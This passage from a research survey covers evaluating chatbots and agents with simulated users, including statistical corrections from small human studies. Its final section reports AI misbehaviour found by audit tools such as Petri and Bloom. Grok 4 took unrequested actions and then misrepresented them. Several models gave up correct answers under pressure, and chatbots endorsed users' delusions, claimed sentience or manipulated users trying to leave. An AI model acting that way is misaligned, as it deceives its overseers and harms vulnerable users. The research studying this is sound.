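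The result for favouritism was also borderline. Favouritism lowered Kendall's tau by 0.04 on the new suite's measure of ranking agreement, and the interval excluded zero. On SimulatorArena's ratings, the drop was 0.03 and the interval just reached zero. Both drops are smaller than the change from swapping one pair in a ranking of nine agents, although the favoured agent's own position can change more than one would expect from the average.

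The results are more worrying for simulated users that approve broken work. When the researchers combined each older suite's checks into a single score, the normal run scored higher than the faulty one in only 29% to 37% of pairs. An evaluator who chose simulated users by these scores would tend to pick the ones that approve anything. SimulatorArena still counts as having caught this fault, because the faulty runs scored slightly lower on one of its checks, which covers writing style.

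Reading a few conversations may not be a reliable way to find faults in a simulated user. Two people who compared pairs of runs identified the faulty one with an accuracy of 0.56, where guessing gives 0.5. Their accuracy was only 0.68 when the simulated user had switched language, which should be obvious, so the low figures may partly reflect how they understood the task.

### Detecting a fault and filtering it out

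A check that detects a fault on average can still be nearly useless for removing faulty conversations. Suppose scores for sound conversations have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a fault lowers the score by 4. Over 400 pairs of sound and faulty conversations, the average drop has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the fault is easy to detect. But an evaluator filtering a collection of conversations has only individual scores, and most of the variation in those has nothing to do with the fault. A cutoff that lets through 5% of the faulty conversations would keep only about 11% of the sound ones.

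The real figures are similar. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues pooled 2,636 runs with faults that affect individual conversations, such as a changed goal or forgotten constraints. Their best check for these faults, which covered the user's manner and standards, scored 0.62 at separating normal runs from faulty ones, where 0.5 is guessing. At a cutoff that accepted 5% of the faulty runs, it accepted 10% of the normal ones. The best checks from the older suites accepted 5% or 6% of the normal runs.

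The same check scored much higher, 0.90, at separating real people's conversations from the faulty simulations. At the same cutoff, it kept 68% of the real conversations, compared with 28% for the best older check. It could barely separate faulty simulations from normal ones, so most of that success probably comes from detecting real people rather than faults.

Filtering whole sets of conversations works well when a fault is everywhere but badly when it is occasional. The measure of ranking agreement scored 0.99 when favouritism was present in every run it could affect, but 0.55 when it was present in only a tenth of them. The best measure for detecting users who approve broken work compares how often simulated and real users do things such as report a bug or ask for a change. It perfectly identified sets in which every user approved broken work. When only a quarter of the users did, it scored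 0.14, meaning that it usually rated the faulty set as better. The normal simulated users presumably complained more than real people do, so adding a few who never complained made the average more realistic. Stopping early had a similar effect, because normal simulated users sent more messages than real ones and cutting their conversations short made them look more typical.

### Six simulated users on real sessions

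The researchers then used their suite to compare six simulated users on 351 real sessions, involving 348 people and 23 languages, with nine agents. To rank the agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the user's reactions, and each agent received a satisfaction score:

$$\text{satisfaction} = \frac{N_{\text{accept}} + N_{\text{stop}} - N_{\text{correct}} - N_{\text{reject}}}{N_{\text{reactions}} + N_{\text{stop}}}$$

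$N_{\text{reactions}}$ also includes neutral reactions, such as asking for something extra. The reference ranking came from about 1,000 other real sessions per agent, scored in the same way. The table gives the suite's three scores, each out of 100, and their geometric mean.

| Simulated user | Ranking agents | Resemblance to users as a group | Fidelity to the individual | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
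| New design, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena, GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| New design, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| New design, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS, 9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

SimulatorArena's user had the best ranking agreement, with a tau of 0.67 (30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order, if there were no ties), compared with 0.44 (26 pairs) for the user with the best overall score. With only nine agents, a difference of four pairs is weak evidence that it ranks agents better, and the overall lead of 70 to 69 is even weaker evidence of a real difference. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the design from that of the model, because the older designs ran on different models from the new one.

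The reference ranking reflects real people's behaviour but not their stated opinions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 interpreted both their messages and the simulated users' messages, which may inflate the agreement between the two groups. The formula also counts the end of a session as a sign of satisfaction, so a person who gives up in frustration improves the agent's score.

Some of the faults the suite finds in individual conversations are clear. One person repeatedly asked for a payment card image in 8K resolution, but the simulated user noticed that the image was much smaller and approved it anyway. Another simulated user, standing in for someone with no coding background, told the agent which lines of code to change. Other verdicts are debatable. One person wanted to start a YouTube channel and settled on alternate history after the agent suggested it. The simulated user, talking to a different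 agent, chose internet mysteries. The suite rated this a major departure from the person's goal, while VISTA's goal check and a similar one from SWE-Together gave it full marks. But the person's opening request didn't mention a topic, and the same person might well have chosen a different one if another agent had made different suggestions.

Neither a simulated user's resemblance to users as a group nor its fidelity to the individual reliably predicts how well it ranks agents. Across the six simulated users, the score for ranking agents has almost no correlation with group resemblance (rho = −0.06) and a moderate correlation with individual fidelity (rho = 0.49). With so few simulated users, even the moderate correlation could easily be due to chance.

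## Adding a small human study to a large simulation

No check on a simulated user's behaviour reliably predicts how well it ranks systems, so an evaluator who wants to rely on a simulated ranking or success rate has to recruit some people. A small human study can show how far to trust a larger simulation. It can also correct the simulated result, although the correction often helps less than hoped.

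### Designing the human study

Researchers should choose the claim they want to support first, because it determines which systems people need to try. If the claim is about one system's success rate, people only need to try that system. If it is that one version of a restaurant booking system is better than another, people need to talk to both. Showing that a simulated user ranks systems correctly requires human results for many systems, including several of similar quality.

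The tasks should be a random sample from the simulation's pool, with some from every domain and difficulty level. The evaluator can oversample rare kinds of task. If complaints make up 10% of a restaurant's requests, the evaluator might devote 30 of 100 conversations to them and then weight them at 10% in the overall success rate. Difficulty levels should come from an earlier set of runs, to avoid the bias that affected *Lost in Simulation*.

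People and simulated users then attempt the same tasks with the same systems, turn limit and scorer. The evaluator assigns people to systems at random, and nobody does the same task twice, since the second attempt would benefit from the first. The evaluator should also save the simulated results and settle the analysis before the human results come in. Otherwise, they could try several simulated users and report whichever happens to agree best with the human results.

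For each task, the evaluator can record whether the person succeeded, whether the simulated user did, and who was responsible for any failure. Comparing only the two overall success rates would discard most of this information. *CUEing User Simulators* reports an adjusted success rate that excludes failures due to the user or the test environment. This rate is 75% for its human reference. The paper also looks at pairs of human conversations on the same task in which one succeeded and the other failed, and measures the share of these pairs in which the simulated outcomes also differ. A simulated user that does well on this measure captures some of the differences between people, not just between tasks.

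### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose the budget covers 900 human conversations. The evaluator can spread them over many systems or concentrate them on a few:

| Systems | Conversations per system | Smallest difference the study would usually detect (points) | Correlation to expect from a perfect simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 11 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 150 | 16 | 0.93 |
| 9 | 100 | 19 | 0.90 |
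| 18 | 50 | 27 | 0.82 |

The third column assumes success rates near 60%, and "usually" means 80% of the time. The last column is below 1 because human results contain chance error, so even a simulation that gave every system's true success rate wouldn't match them exactly. If the true rates have a standard deviation of $s$ across systems, the average rate is $p$ and each system has $m$ conversations, the expected correlation is about

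$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{s^2 + p(1-p)/m}}$$

The table uses a wide spread of 10 points for $s$. With a spread of 3 points and 100 conversations per system, even a perfect simulation would have an expected correlation of only 0.52, which would make it look mediocre.

That is a reason to collect more conversations per system. Including more systems also helps because, as described earlier, a correlation over only a few is very imprecise.

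The best way to divide the conversations therefore depends on what the study is meant to show. An evaluator choosing between two versions should use all 900 on those two, which would usually be enough to detect a difference of about 9 points. An evaluator testing whether a simulated user can rank a broad range of systems should probably include as many systems as possible, with 50 to 100 conversations each. A compromise is to hold 50 conversations with each of ten systems and divide the other 400 between the two leaders. Comparing the leaders on those 400 alone avoids favouring a system that was lucky in the first round.

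Giving every system the same tasks also makes the comparison more precise for the same budget, because a hard task then lowers every system's score. If two systems' outcomes on the same task have a correlation of 0.3, using shared tasks reduces the standard error of the difference by about 16%.

### Correcting a simulated success rate

Suppose a booking system has 1,100 test tasks. People attempt 100 of them, chosen at random, and succeed on 60. The simulated user succeeds on 76 of the same 100, and both succeed on 56. The simulated user succeeds on 78% of the other 1,000 tasks.

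The simulated rate of 78% has a standard error of only 1.3 points, but the human results show that it is much too high. People's 60% is unbiased but has a standard error of 4.9 points. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a way to combine a small set of real measurements with a large set of predictions. In its simplest form, it subtracts the predictions' average error on the shared cases:

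$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i) - Y_i\big)$$

Here $Y_i$ is 1 if the person succeeded in shared task $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $f(X_i)$ is defined the same way for the simulated user. There are $n = 100$ shared tasks and $N = 1{,}000$ further tasks $\tilde X_j$. The corrected estimate is $78 - (76 - 60) = 62\%$.

Its standard error comes from the variation in the simulated user's errors on the shared tasks and the variation in its results on the further ones. The simulated user succeeded where the person failed in 20 tasks, and the reverse happened in 4. The difference $f - Y$ therefore has a variance of $0.24 - 0.16^2 = 0.2144$, and the standard error is

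$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2144}{100} + \frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.048$$

The result is 4.8 points, barely better than the 4.9 from people alone. Adding a thousand simulated conversations helped about as much as adding four more people would have.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, improve on this with a weight $\lambda$ that controls how much the simulation counts:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda\left(\bar f_N - \bar f_n\right)$$

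$\bar Y$ is people's success rate, and $\bar f_n$ and $\bar f_N$ are the simulated user's rates on the shared and further tasks. A weight of 0 ignores the simulation, and a weight of 1 gives the plain correction. The weight with the smallest standard error is

$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y, f)}{(1 + n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)} = \frac{0.56 - 0.60 \times 0.76}{1.1 \times 0.76 \times 0.24} \approx 0.52$$

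The estimate becomes $60 + 0.52 \times (78 - 76) = 61\%$, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y - \lambda f)}{n} + \frac{\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.181}{100} + \frac{0.046}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.043$$

That is 4.3 points, the precision that about 129 people would have given without any simulation. (Estimating the simulated user's variance from all 1,100 tasks gives a weight of 0.55 and the same rounded results.)

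This form of the equation also shows why the correction works. The simulated user did 2 points worse on the shared tasks than on the rest, which suggests the shared tasks were slightly harder than average. The estimate therefore moves up a little from people's 60%. The 16-point overstatement doesn't affect the estimate.

### Why task-by-task agreement matters

The gain depends on whether the simulated user succeeds and fails in the same tasks as people. In every case in the table below, people succeed in 60 of the shared tasks and the simulated user in 76, so the average overstatement stays the same and only the overlap between their successes varies.

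| Tasks in which both succeed | Correlation between outcomes | Standard error, plain correction (points) | Standard error, tuned correction (points) | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 0.02 | 6.6 | 4.9 | 100 |
| 56 | 0.50 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 129 |
| 60 | 0.69 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 176 |

In the first row, the overlap is what chance would produce, so the plain correction is considerably worse than ignoring the simulation, and the tuned version gives the simulation almost no weight. In the last row, the simulated user succeeds in every task that people succeed in, and adding the simulation helps as much as adding 76 people to the study.

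Simulating more tasks hardly helps. With a correlation of 0.50, even an unlimited number would reduce the tuned standard error only from 4.31 to 4.25 points. Running each task several times and averaging the results is more promising, because it removes some of the randomness that hides the agreement. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) recommends this for simulated experiments. When they used GPT-4o-mini to predict how often people would click on headlines, most of the improvement came from the first few repetitions.

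Whether the correction saves money depends on the prices of simulation and human conversations. At the prices in Dou and colleagues' tutoring study, simulating all 1,100 tasks would cost $99, and the 29 extra people the correction replaces would cost $155. The plain correction would save only about $19 in human conversations, so the evaluator would lose money.

The same equations work for the difference between two systems. The evaluator has people try both systems on the shared tasks and replaces each success or failure with the difference between the two outcomes. The gain is probably smaller. Much of the agreement between people and simulated users likely comes from some tasks being hard for everyone, and subtracting one system's result from the other's removes this source of agreement.

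### Results with simulated survey respondents

There seem to be no published uses of prediction-powered inference with simulated users of dialogue systems. The closest tests involve surveys, where a language model answers as a particular person might. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) estimated average answers to three questions about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court. Without correction, its four methods of simulating respondents were off by an average of 35% to 86%. The tuned correction, which used 100 human responses each time, reduced this to 3% to 5%.

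However, much of that improvement came from the 100 people. The tuned weights were low, averaging 0.05 to 0.3, and the simulation added at most 14% to the effective number of respondents. The plain correction was on average about a third less efficient than using the human responses alone. Larger samples show a similar pattern. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment on moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. They also ask whether a researcher who has collected enough human data to estimate the simulation's bias still needs the simulation.

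Better predictions can bring much larger gains. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (Ye, Zhao and Wang, 2025) estimated the average rating in a collection of wine reviews with 48% to 54% fewer human ratings than were needed without a model. A review's text presumably predicts its rating much better than a person's age and income predict their opinions. It isn't clear whether dialogue is more like the reviews or the opinions, but an evaluator can find out from the shared tasks before paying for a large simulation.

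### Separate people for improving and testing

An evaluator may also want to use the human conversations to improve the simulated user, for example by fine-tuning it or choosing among several prompts. Those same conversations then can't serve as a fair test or be used for an ordinary correction, which assumes that the simulated user is independent of the human data.

Correcting a simulation with human data can fail when the model was fine-tuned on the same data. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 74 people's answers to a South Korean survey about COVID-19 and used it to predict the answers of the other 1,392 respondents. The survey measured how accurate false claims seemed on a four-point scale. The model's average was 1.57, while people's was 2.04. Correcting the estimate with the same 74 people's answers moved it only to 1.58. If a model has memorised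 those answers, its measured error on them is zero, so there is nothing to subtract. The correction moved a model without fine-tuning from 1.77 to 2.12, much closer to the human average.

It is safest to divide the human conversations at random before anyone looks at them. With 1,000 responses, Krsteski and colleagues got the smallest error by using 200 to fine-tune the model and 800 to correct it. Using more for fine-tuning gave more precise estimates on average, but with more error and more uncertainty about the gain. The best split will vary, but using every response for fine-tuning leaves no way to measure the remaining error.

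Because the correction removes any constant error, fine-tuning should aim to make the model's errors consistent instead of small. Ye and colleagues trained their model this way, which reduced the variance of the final estimate by 22% to 42%. For a booking system, a simulated user that always makes the task easier by the same amount would be more useful than one that is right on average but erratic.

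When there are too few people to divide between training and correction, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) shows how to use the same small set for both. Its method, based on cross-fitting, trains several models, each on a different part of the data, and measures each model's errors only on the people it didn't learn from. This requires several rounds of training, but Zrnic and Candès found it consistently more statistically powerful than setting some people aside.

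### Errors that simulated users share

A cheaper idea is to run several simulated users and recruit people only where their results disagree. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested this with simulated survey respondents. Six language models from four families answered 60 opinion questions as people from each of 12 countries, and their average was compared with real survey results. Some estimates gave the share of a country's people who chose an answer, and others gave the difference in that share between two countries. An estimate was valid if it was clearly within 10 percentage points of the human figure, invalid if it was clearly further away, and unresolved if the samples were too small to tell.

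Disagreement among the models was a much better sign of an invalid estimate for differences than for single countries. An invalid estimate showed more disagreement than a valid one 87% of the time for differences and 71% of the time for single countries, compared with 50% for guessing in both cases.

The reason is that the models tend to make the same mistakes. All six shared 58% of the variation in their errors. If every model overstates support for a policy by 15 points, comparing the models won't reveal the error. About two-thirds of this shared error was also the same in every country, so it cancelled when Zerhoudi subtracted one country's results from another's. The remaining errors were more likely to show up as disagreement between the models.

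Even for differences, agreement was far from a guarantee that an estimate was valid. Of the estimated differences with a clear verdict, 63.7% were invalid. Setting aside the fifth with the most disagreement, as if for people to check, reduced this to 54.8%, and about half of all the remaining estimates had no clear verdict. Disagreement can help an evaluator decide which estimates to check first, but it can't replace checking them.

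Human data from some countries improved the estimates for others. Zerhoudi measured the average error on each question across seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five, which reduced their average error from 19.4 to 12.9 points. Subtracting an unrelated question's error instead made the estimates worse.

These were one-off survey answers, and a conversation gives errors more chances to develop. In an exploratory comparison with recorded persuasion dialogues, all the simulated users overstated people's engagement, so consistently that Zerhoudi couldn't test whether disagreement between them was a warning sign. A system's success rate is like the share in a single country, and the gap between two systems is like the difference between countries. But the gap is easier to estimate only if the simulated users' error is about the same for both systems, so that it mostly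 cancels. Favouritism towards one agent, which Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted in their simulated users, doesn't cancel.

### When a correction stops being valid

A developer who has human results for one version of a system may want to reuse the correction for the next version. In the invented example, people succeeded in 74% of the tasks in which the simulated user succeeded (56 of 76) and in 17% of those in which it failed (4 of 24). If the simulated user succeeds in 90% of tasks with a new version, the predicted human success rate is $0.90 \times 74 + 0.10 \times 17$, or about 68%.

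This prediction holds only if the 74% and 17% still apply. Suppose the new version no longer asks about wheelchair access, but the simulated user mentions it anyway. The system would still succeed in simulation, but fewer of those successes would carry over to people. If the 74% fell to 60%, the true success rate would be about 56%, and the developer would have mistaken a worse system for a better one.

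For experiments that compare two versions of a product, Persson and colleagues require that, once the simulated result is known, knowing which version produced it doesn't help predict what people do. The relationship between simulated and human results must also be the same in the new setting as in the old one. In their data on headlines, the uncorrected model recovered 39% of the effect of phrasing a headline as a question. The two best corrections recovered 62% and 68%, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

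Several kinds of change can break the relationship:

- **The system.** A new version may fail in ways that the simulated user doesn't expose. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that, for simulated users trained on labels from finished conversations, the variance of the results can grow geometrically when the agent changes.
- **The tasks.** A correction based on bookings gives no information about complaints.
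- **The users.** In *Lost in Simulation*, a correction based on speakers of Standard American English would have been far too generous for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Even within one population, an overall correction can hurt a subgroup. In Krsteski and colleagues' diet survey, it reduced the error for six of the seven groups they list but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%.
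- **The evaluation itself.** A new model or prompt for the simulated user changes its errors, and a new scorer may change the results for people too.

A developer with human data on several versions can partly test the correction by calculating it from the older versions and checking whether it predicts the human results for the newest. If it fails, the correction can't be trusted. If it succeeds, that doesn't guarantee it will work for the next version, especially one that differs in a new way. Persson and colleagues point out that this makes simulation hardest to justify where it would be most useful.

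The remaining option is to run a small new study with people. Persson and colleagues suggest choosing its size, $n_p$, to minimise the expected total loss:

$$L(n_p) = n_p c + N \ell \cdot \Pr\big[\,|\hat\tau(n_p) - \tau| > \kappa\,\big]$$

Here $c$ is the cost of each participant, $N$ is now the number of people who will use the new version, and $\ell$ is the expected loss per user from a wrong decision. The probability is the chance that the combined estimate $\hat\tau$ differs from the true effect $\tau$ by more than a tolerable amount $\kappa$. The developer has to guess some of these numbers, but rough guesses may be enough. A restaurant that has reworded its greeting could reasonably skip the new study, while a bank that has replaced the model behind its payments agent should pay for a large one.

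## Assessing the safety and alignment of assistants with simulated users

A restaurant's booking system can do only limited damage, most of which shows up in its database. A general-purpose assistant can also harm people through what it says, for example by agreeing that a user's neighbours are spying on them. Such harm may be rare, depends heavily on who the user is, and is often visible only in the transcript.

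### Failures that need a conversation

An assistant may answer a question correctly and then abandon the answer when the user objects for the third time. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *SPINE* (2026) tests for it in conversations of up to 25 turns, in which each objection responds to the model's last reply. Single-turn tests can give different results from multi-turn ones. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) put five models under pressure to change their answers. Grok 4.2's reasoning gave in to the pressure in 37% of the single-turn tests but only 11% of the multi-turn ones, while three of the other four models showed no such drop. Appeals to authority were more effective than social pressure in single-turn tests but less effective in multi-turn ones.

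An assistant's encouragement of false beliefs and dependence also tends to develop gradually. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of people who became caught up in delusions while using chatbots. In every case, the chatbot had professed love or close friendship and had misrepresented its sentience or abilities. The paper also cites evidence that companion apps manipulate users by playing on their emotions when they try to end a conversation. Testing for this manipulation requires a simulated user that sometimes tries to leave.

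Whether an agent should act without asking depends on what the user has agreed to so far. If a diner asks whether a restaurant could move a booking to Saturday, an agent that moves it has overstepped, though the same action would be right if the diner agreed to the change in the next message.

In all these tests, the simulated user affects the result. It may never do what triggers a failure, or may do it much more often than people would. The assistant may also recognise that it is in a test.

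### Human-like behaviour, checked with 1,101 people

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) measured how often assistants behave as if they were human, which can lead users to trust them too much or become attached to them. The researchers tracked 14 behaviours, including claiming to have a body or a childhood, expressing empathy, and using "I". They wrote 120 opening questions, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?", and adapted each to eight situations, from planning a trip to coping with burnout. Gemini 1.5 Pro then played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four assistants.

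For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the cases first appeared after the opening exchange, so a single-turn test would have missed those cases. All four assistants showed a similar mix of behaviours, mostly first-person pronoun use and relationship-building behaviours such as validation.

To test whether these counts reflect how people perceive the model, the researchers had 1,101 participants each talk to one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro for 10 to 20 minutes. They instructed one version to show the behaviours often and the other to show them rarely. Participants rated the first version 4.0 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25, and described the first in more human terms.

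The automated measure therefore captures something that people notice. But the two versions were designed to be very different, and participants didn't compare the four original assistants, so the study doesn't show that the measure could rank similar products. Human-like behaviour is also not harmful in itself, and Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that some of the behaviours are fairly innocuous.

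They also simulated the user with other models and personas. The frequencies changed, but relationship-building remained the most common of the four categories of behaviour, which suggests that the general pattern is robust. A user seeking emotional support drew out slightly more relationship-building than the standard user did.

### Medical advice that worked better for simulated patients

The clearest warning about relying on simulation comes from a randomised study of medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical situations, drawn from a set of ten. Participants had to decide what kind of care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control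 group used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or a health website.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models, and then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient in 300 conversations:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition (%) | Chose the right level of care (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9 | 56.3 |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7 | 57.3 |
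| People using the models | under 34.5 | under 44.2 |

People who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing care, and were worse at naming conditions. Simulated patients did much better than people at both tasks. In choosing care, the simulated patients scored almost the same as the models alone, so testing with them revealed little about how well people do when they use a model.

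The simulation also gave little indication of which scenarios people would find difficult. When simulated patients scored 30 points higher on one scenario than on another in choosing the level of care, people scored only 6 to 10 points higher, depending on the model. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and human scores. Simulated patients were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

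People had trouble describing their symptoms and using the answers. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 opening messages left out information the model needed. The person added symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Two participants described a severe headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, the signs of a dangerous bleed around the brain. The model told the one who mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly to seek emergency care, and told the other to lie down in a dark room. The model suggested a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but even then many people left it out of their final answer.

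The simulated patient was told it had no medical knowledge, but GPT-4o has plenty, which may have helped it choose what to mention and which suggestion to believe. A better simulated patient might have matched people more closely. The assistants date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking about missing symptoms. The human participants were also only imagining that they were ill. Still, a developer who relied on these simulated patients would have thought the assistants considerably more useful, and probably safer, than they were.

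### Audits in which a model plays the user

Simulated patients cover only one kind of conversation. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for searching for many kinds of misbehaviour at once. A researcher writes a short "seed" instruction describing a situation. An auditor model then plays the user, makes up the results of any tools the assistant calls, and adapts its approach to the assistant's replies. A judge model scores the transcript. According to Anthropic, Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The company has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that outsiders will see the results as neutral.

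Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tested each model on 181 seeds with two different auditors, and three judges scored the conversations. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. It would take an action nobody had requested, then misrepresent what it had done when the auditor asked. A fixed list of prompts would probably have missed the misrepresentation, because the follow-up question depends on what the assistant did first.

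The scores are useful mainly for comparing models. Anthropic points out that the absolute values depend on how many seeds could plausibly bring out each behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary. A score of 0.2 for deception therefore doesn't mean that a model deceives one user in five.

*Bloom*, a companion tool from Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), measures how often a model shows one particular behaviour. It has four stages, in which language models analyse the behaviour, invent scenarios, play the user and any tools, and judge the result. One test covers "delusional sycophancy", where an assistant endorses and worsens a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs, such as being able to talk to a pet by telepathy. The researchers ran three sets of 100 five-turn conversations on each of 16 models and measured the share of conversations that scored at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour.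 On 40 transcripts from various tests, the judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.86.

Bloom's ability to detect the behaviors it looks for was tested on ten models, each given secret instructions to behave oddly in a different way. Bloom distinguished nine of them from the original models. The tenth was instructed to promote itself, but the original model turned out to do so just as much.

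But the result depended on which model played the user. One of the altered models had instructions to become increasingly peppy as the conversation went on. The gap between it and the original was about 6 points with most models playing the user, but only 1 point with GPT-5. A team that used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the altered model was normal.

### Simulated users who argue about facts

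A sycophancy test needs a user who disagrees with the assistant at the right moments. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed one of the user's beliefs. Huang then had simulated users write the next message and compared it with the real user's message.

Among people who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. The main simulated user, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It responded mostly to whether the assistant was right:

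| What the assistant did | Real users who pushed back (%) | Luna (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user, correctly | 19.3 | 21.1 |
| Challenged the user, incorrectly | 23.8 | 48.8 |
| Endorsed the user's view, correctly | 7.2 | 16.2 |
| Endorsed the user's view, incorrectly | 12.2 | 58.1 |

In the last row, Luna often argued against the position it was supposed to hold. One person made a mistaken argument about black holes, and the assistant agreed with part of it. The person repeated the argument, but Luna explained why it was wrong.

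The figures on correctness are exploratory, and language models supplied all the labels. Among the other simulated users, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did better, reacting to being challenged about as strongly as people did, but they pushed back far too often overall.

A user like Luna pushes back mainly when the assistant is wrong and should change its answer. An assistant that abandons correct answers under pressure would therefore face less of it and could look less sycophantic than it is. An evaluator can avoid this by telling the simulated user to object whether or not the answer is correct, but the resulting failure rate then applies only to users that persistent, and few people would object 25 times in a row.

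### Simulated users in distress

Some of the most serious reported harms involve people with mental-health problems. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) used Petri to simulate such people in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. They created 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities, such as depression and psychosis, with six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky plan or growing dependent on the chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each profile three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns.

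Instructions for these simulated users can be very specific. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a user who is becoming emotionally dependent might tell the chatbot "my friend called but i didn't feel like picking up". The instructions change as the user's distress grows.

Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots' behaviour became more concerning as conversations went on, and was worst with users showing signs of psychosis or mania. Simulated users who were psychologically healthy but had the same six aims produced significantly lower scores. The differences between chatbots also depended on the user, which a single average over all 30 profiles would not show. Grok 3 and Grok 4 scored close to the other chatbots with users who had obsessive-compulsive disorder, but far worse with manic users.

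Twenty-seven clinicians rated samples of the conversations. Their ratings of concerning behaviour correlated with the judge model's at 0.49, slightly higher than the correlation of 0.41 between clinicians. They rated 80% of the exchanges as at least broadly plausible.

The comparison of chatbots is less secure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for concerning behaviour, 1.02 on a scale from 1 to 10, when Claude models also played the user and judged the result. Its score rose to 1.9 with GPT-5 in both roles. Weilnhammer and colleagues consider this enough to rule out favouritism, because 1.9 is still below the next-best chatbot's score of 3.02 in the original test. But they don't report retesting the other eight chatbots with GPT-5, so the size of the lead remains uncertain.

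They also describe their results as a "risk floor". This is reasonable for the range of failures, since real users will surely run into others. It doesn't hold for the failure rate, because the simulated users had instructions to provoke a safety failure and real users don't.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations instead of simulated users. Its 589 excerpts were selected from the chat histories of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. The model being tested receives a conversation up to one of the person's messages and writes the next reply. The test then returns to the original transcript, so the new reply never affects what comes next. GPT-5.4 showed behaviours such as endorsing delusions in 15.6% of its replies, and one version of Grok 4.20 did so in about 70%.

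When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A simulated conversation of five or ten turns is too short to reveal this increase.

Replaying real conversations has its own bias. When GPT-4o answered the selected messages again, 50.3% of its replies showed delusional behaviours, compared with 86.2% of the original replies, most of which also came from GPT-4o. Moore and colleagues expected this drop because they had picked conversations that went badly. The method also can't show whether a better reply would have helped, since the person's next message is fixed. A simulated user can respond to a changed reply. When Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced one concerning reply with a safer version, the chatbot's behaviour remained less concerning for the next five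 turns, but it is unknown whether a person in the same state would respond equally well.

### How the mix of users can reverse a ranking

Evaluators looking for harm to vulnerable people naturally simulate many of them. This makes failures easier to find but can change which assistant looks safer. Suppose assistant A fails 10% of vulnerable users and 0.5% of others, while assistant B fails 4% and 0.8%. If a share $v$ of users is vulnerable, the overall failure rates in per cent are

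$$F_A = 10v + 0.5(1 - v), \qquad F_B = 4v + 0.8(1 - v)$$

| Share of users who are vulnerable (%) | A fails (%) | B fails (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.25 | 2.40 |
| 4.8 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

In a simulation where half the users are vulnerable, B looks more than twice as safe as A. If only 1% of real users are vulnerable, A fails less often overall, even though the simulated users in this example behave exactly like real ones. The ranking reverses when about 4.8% of users are vulnerable.

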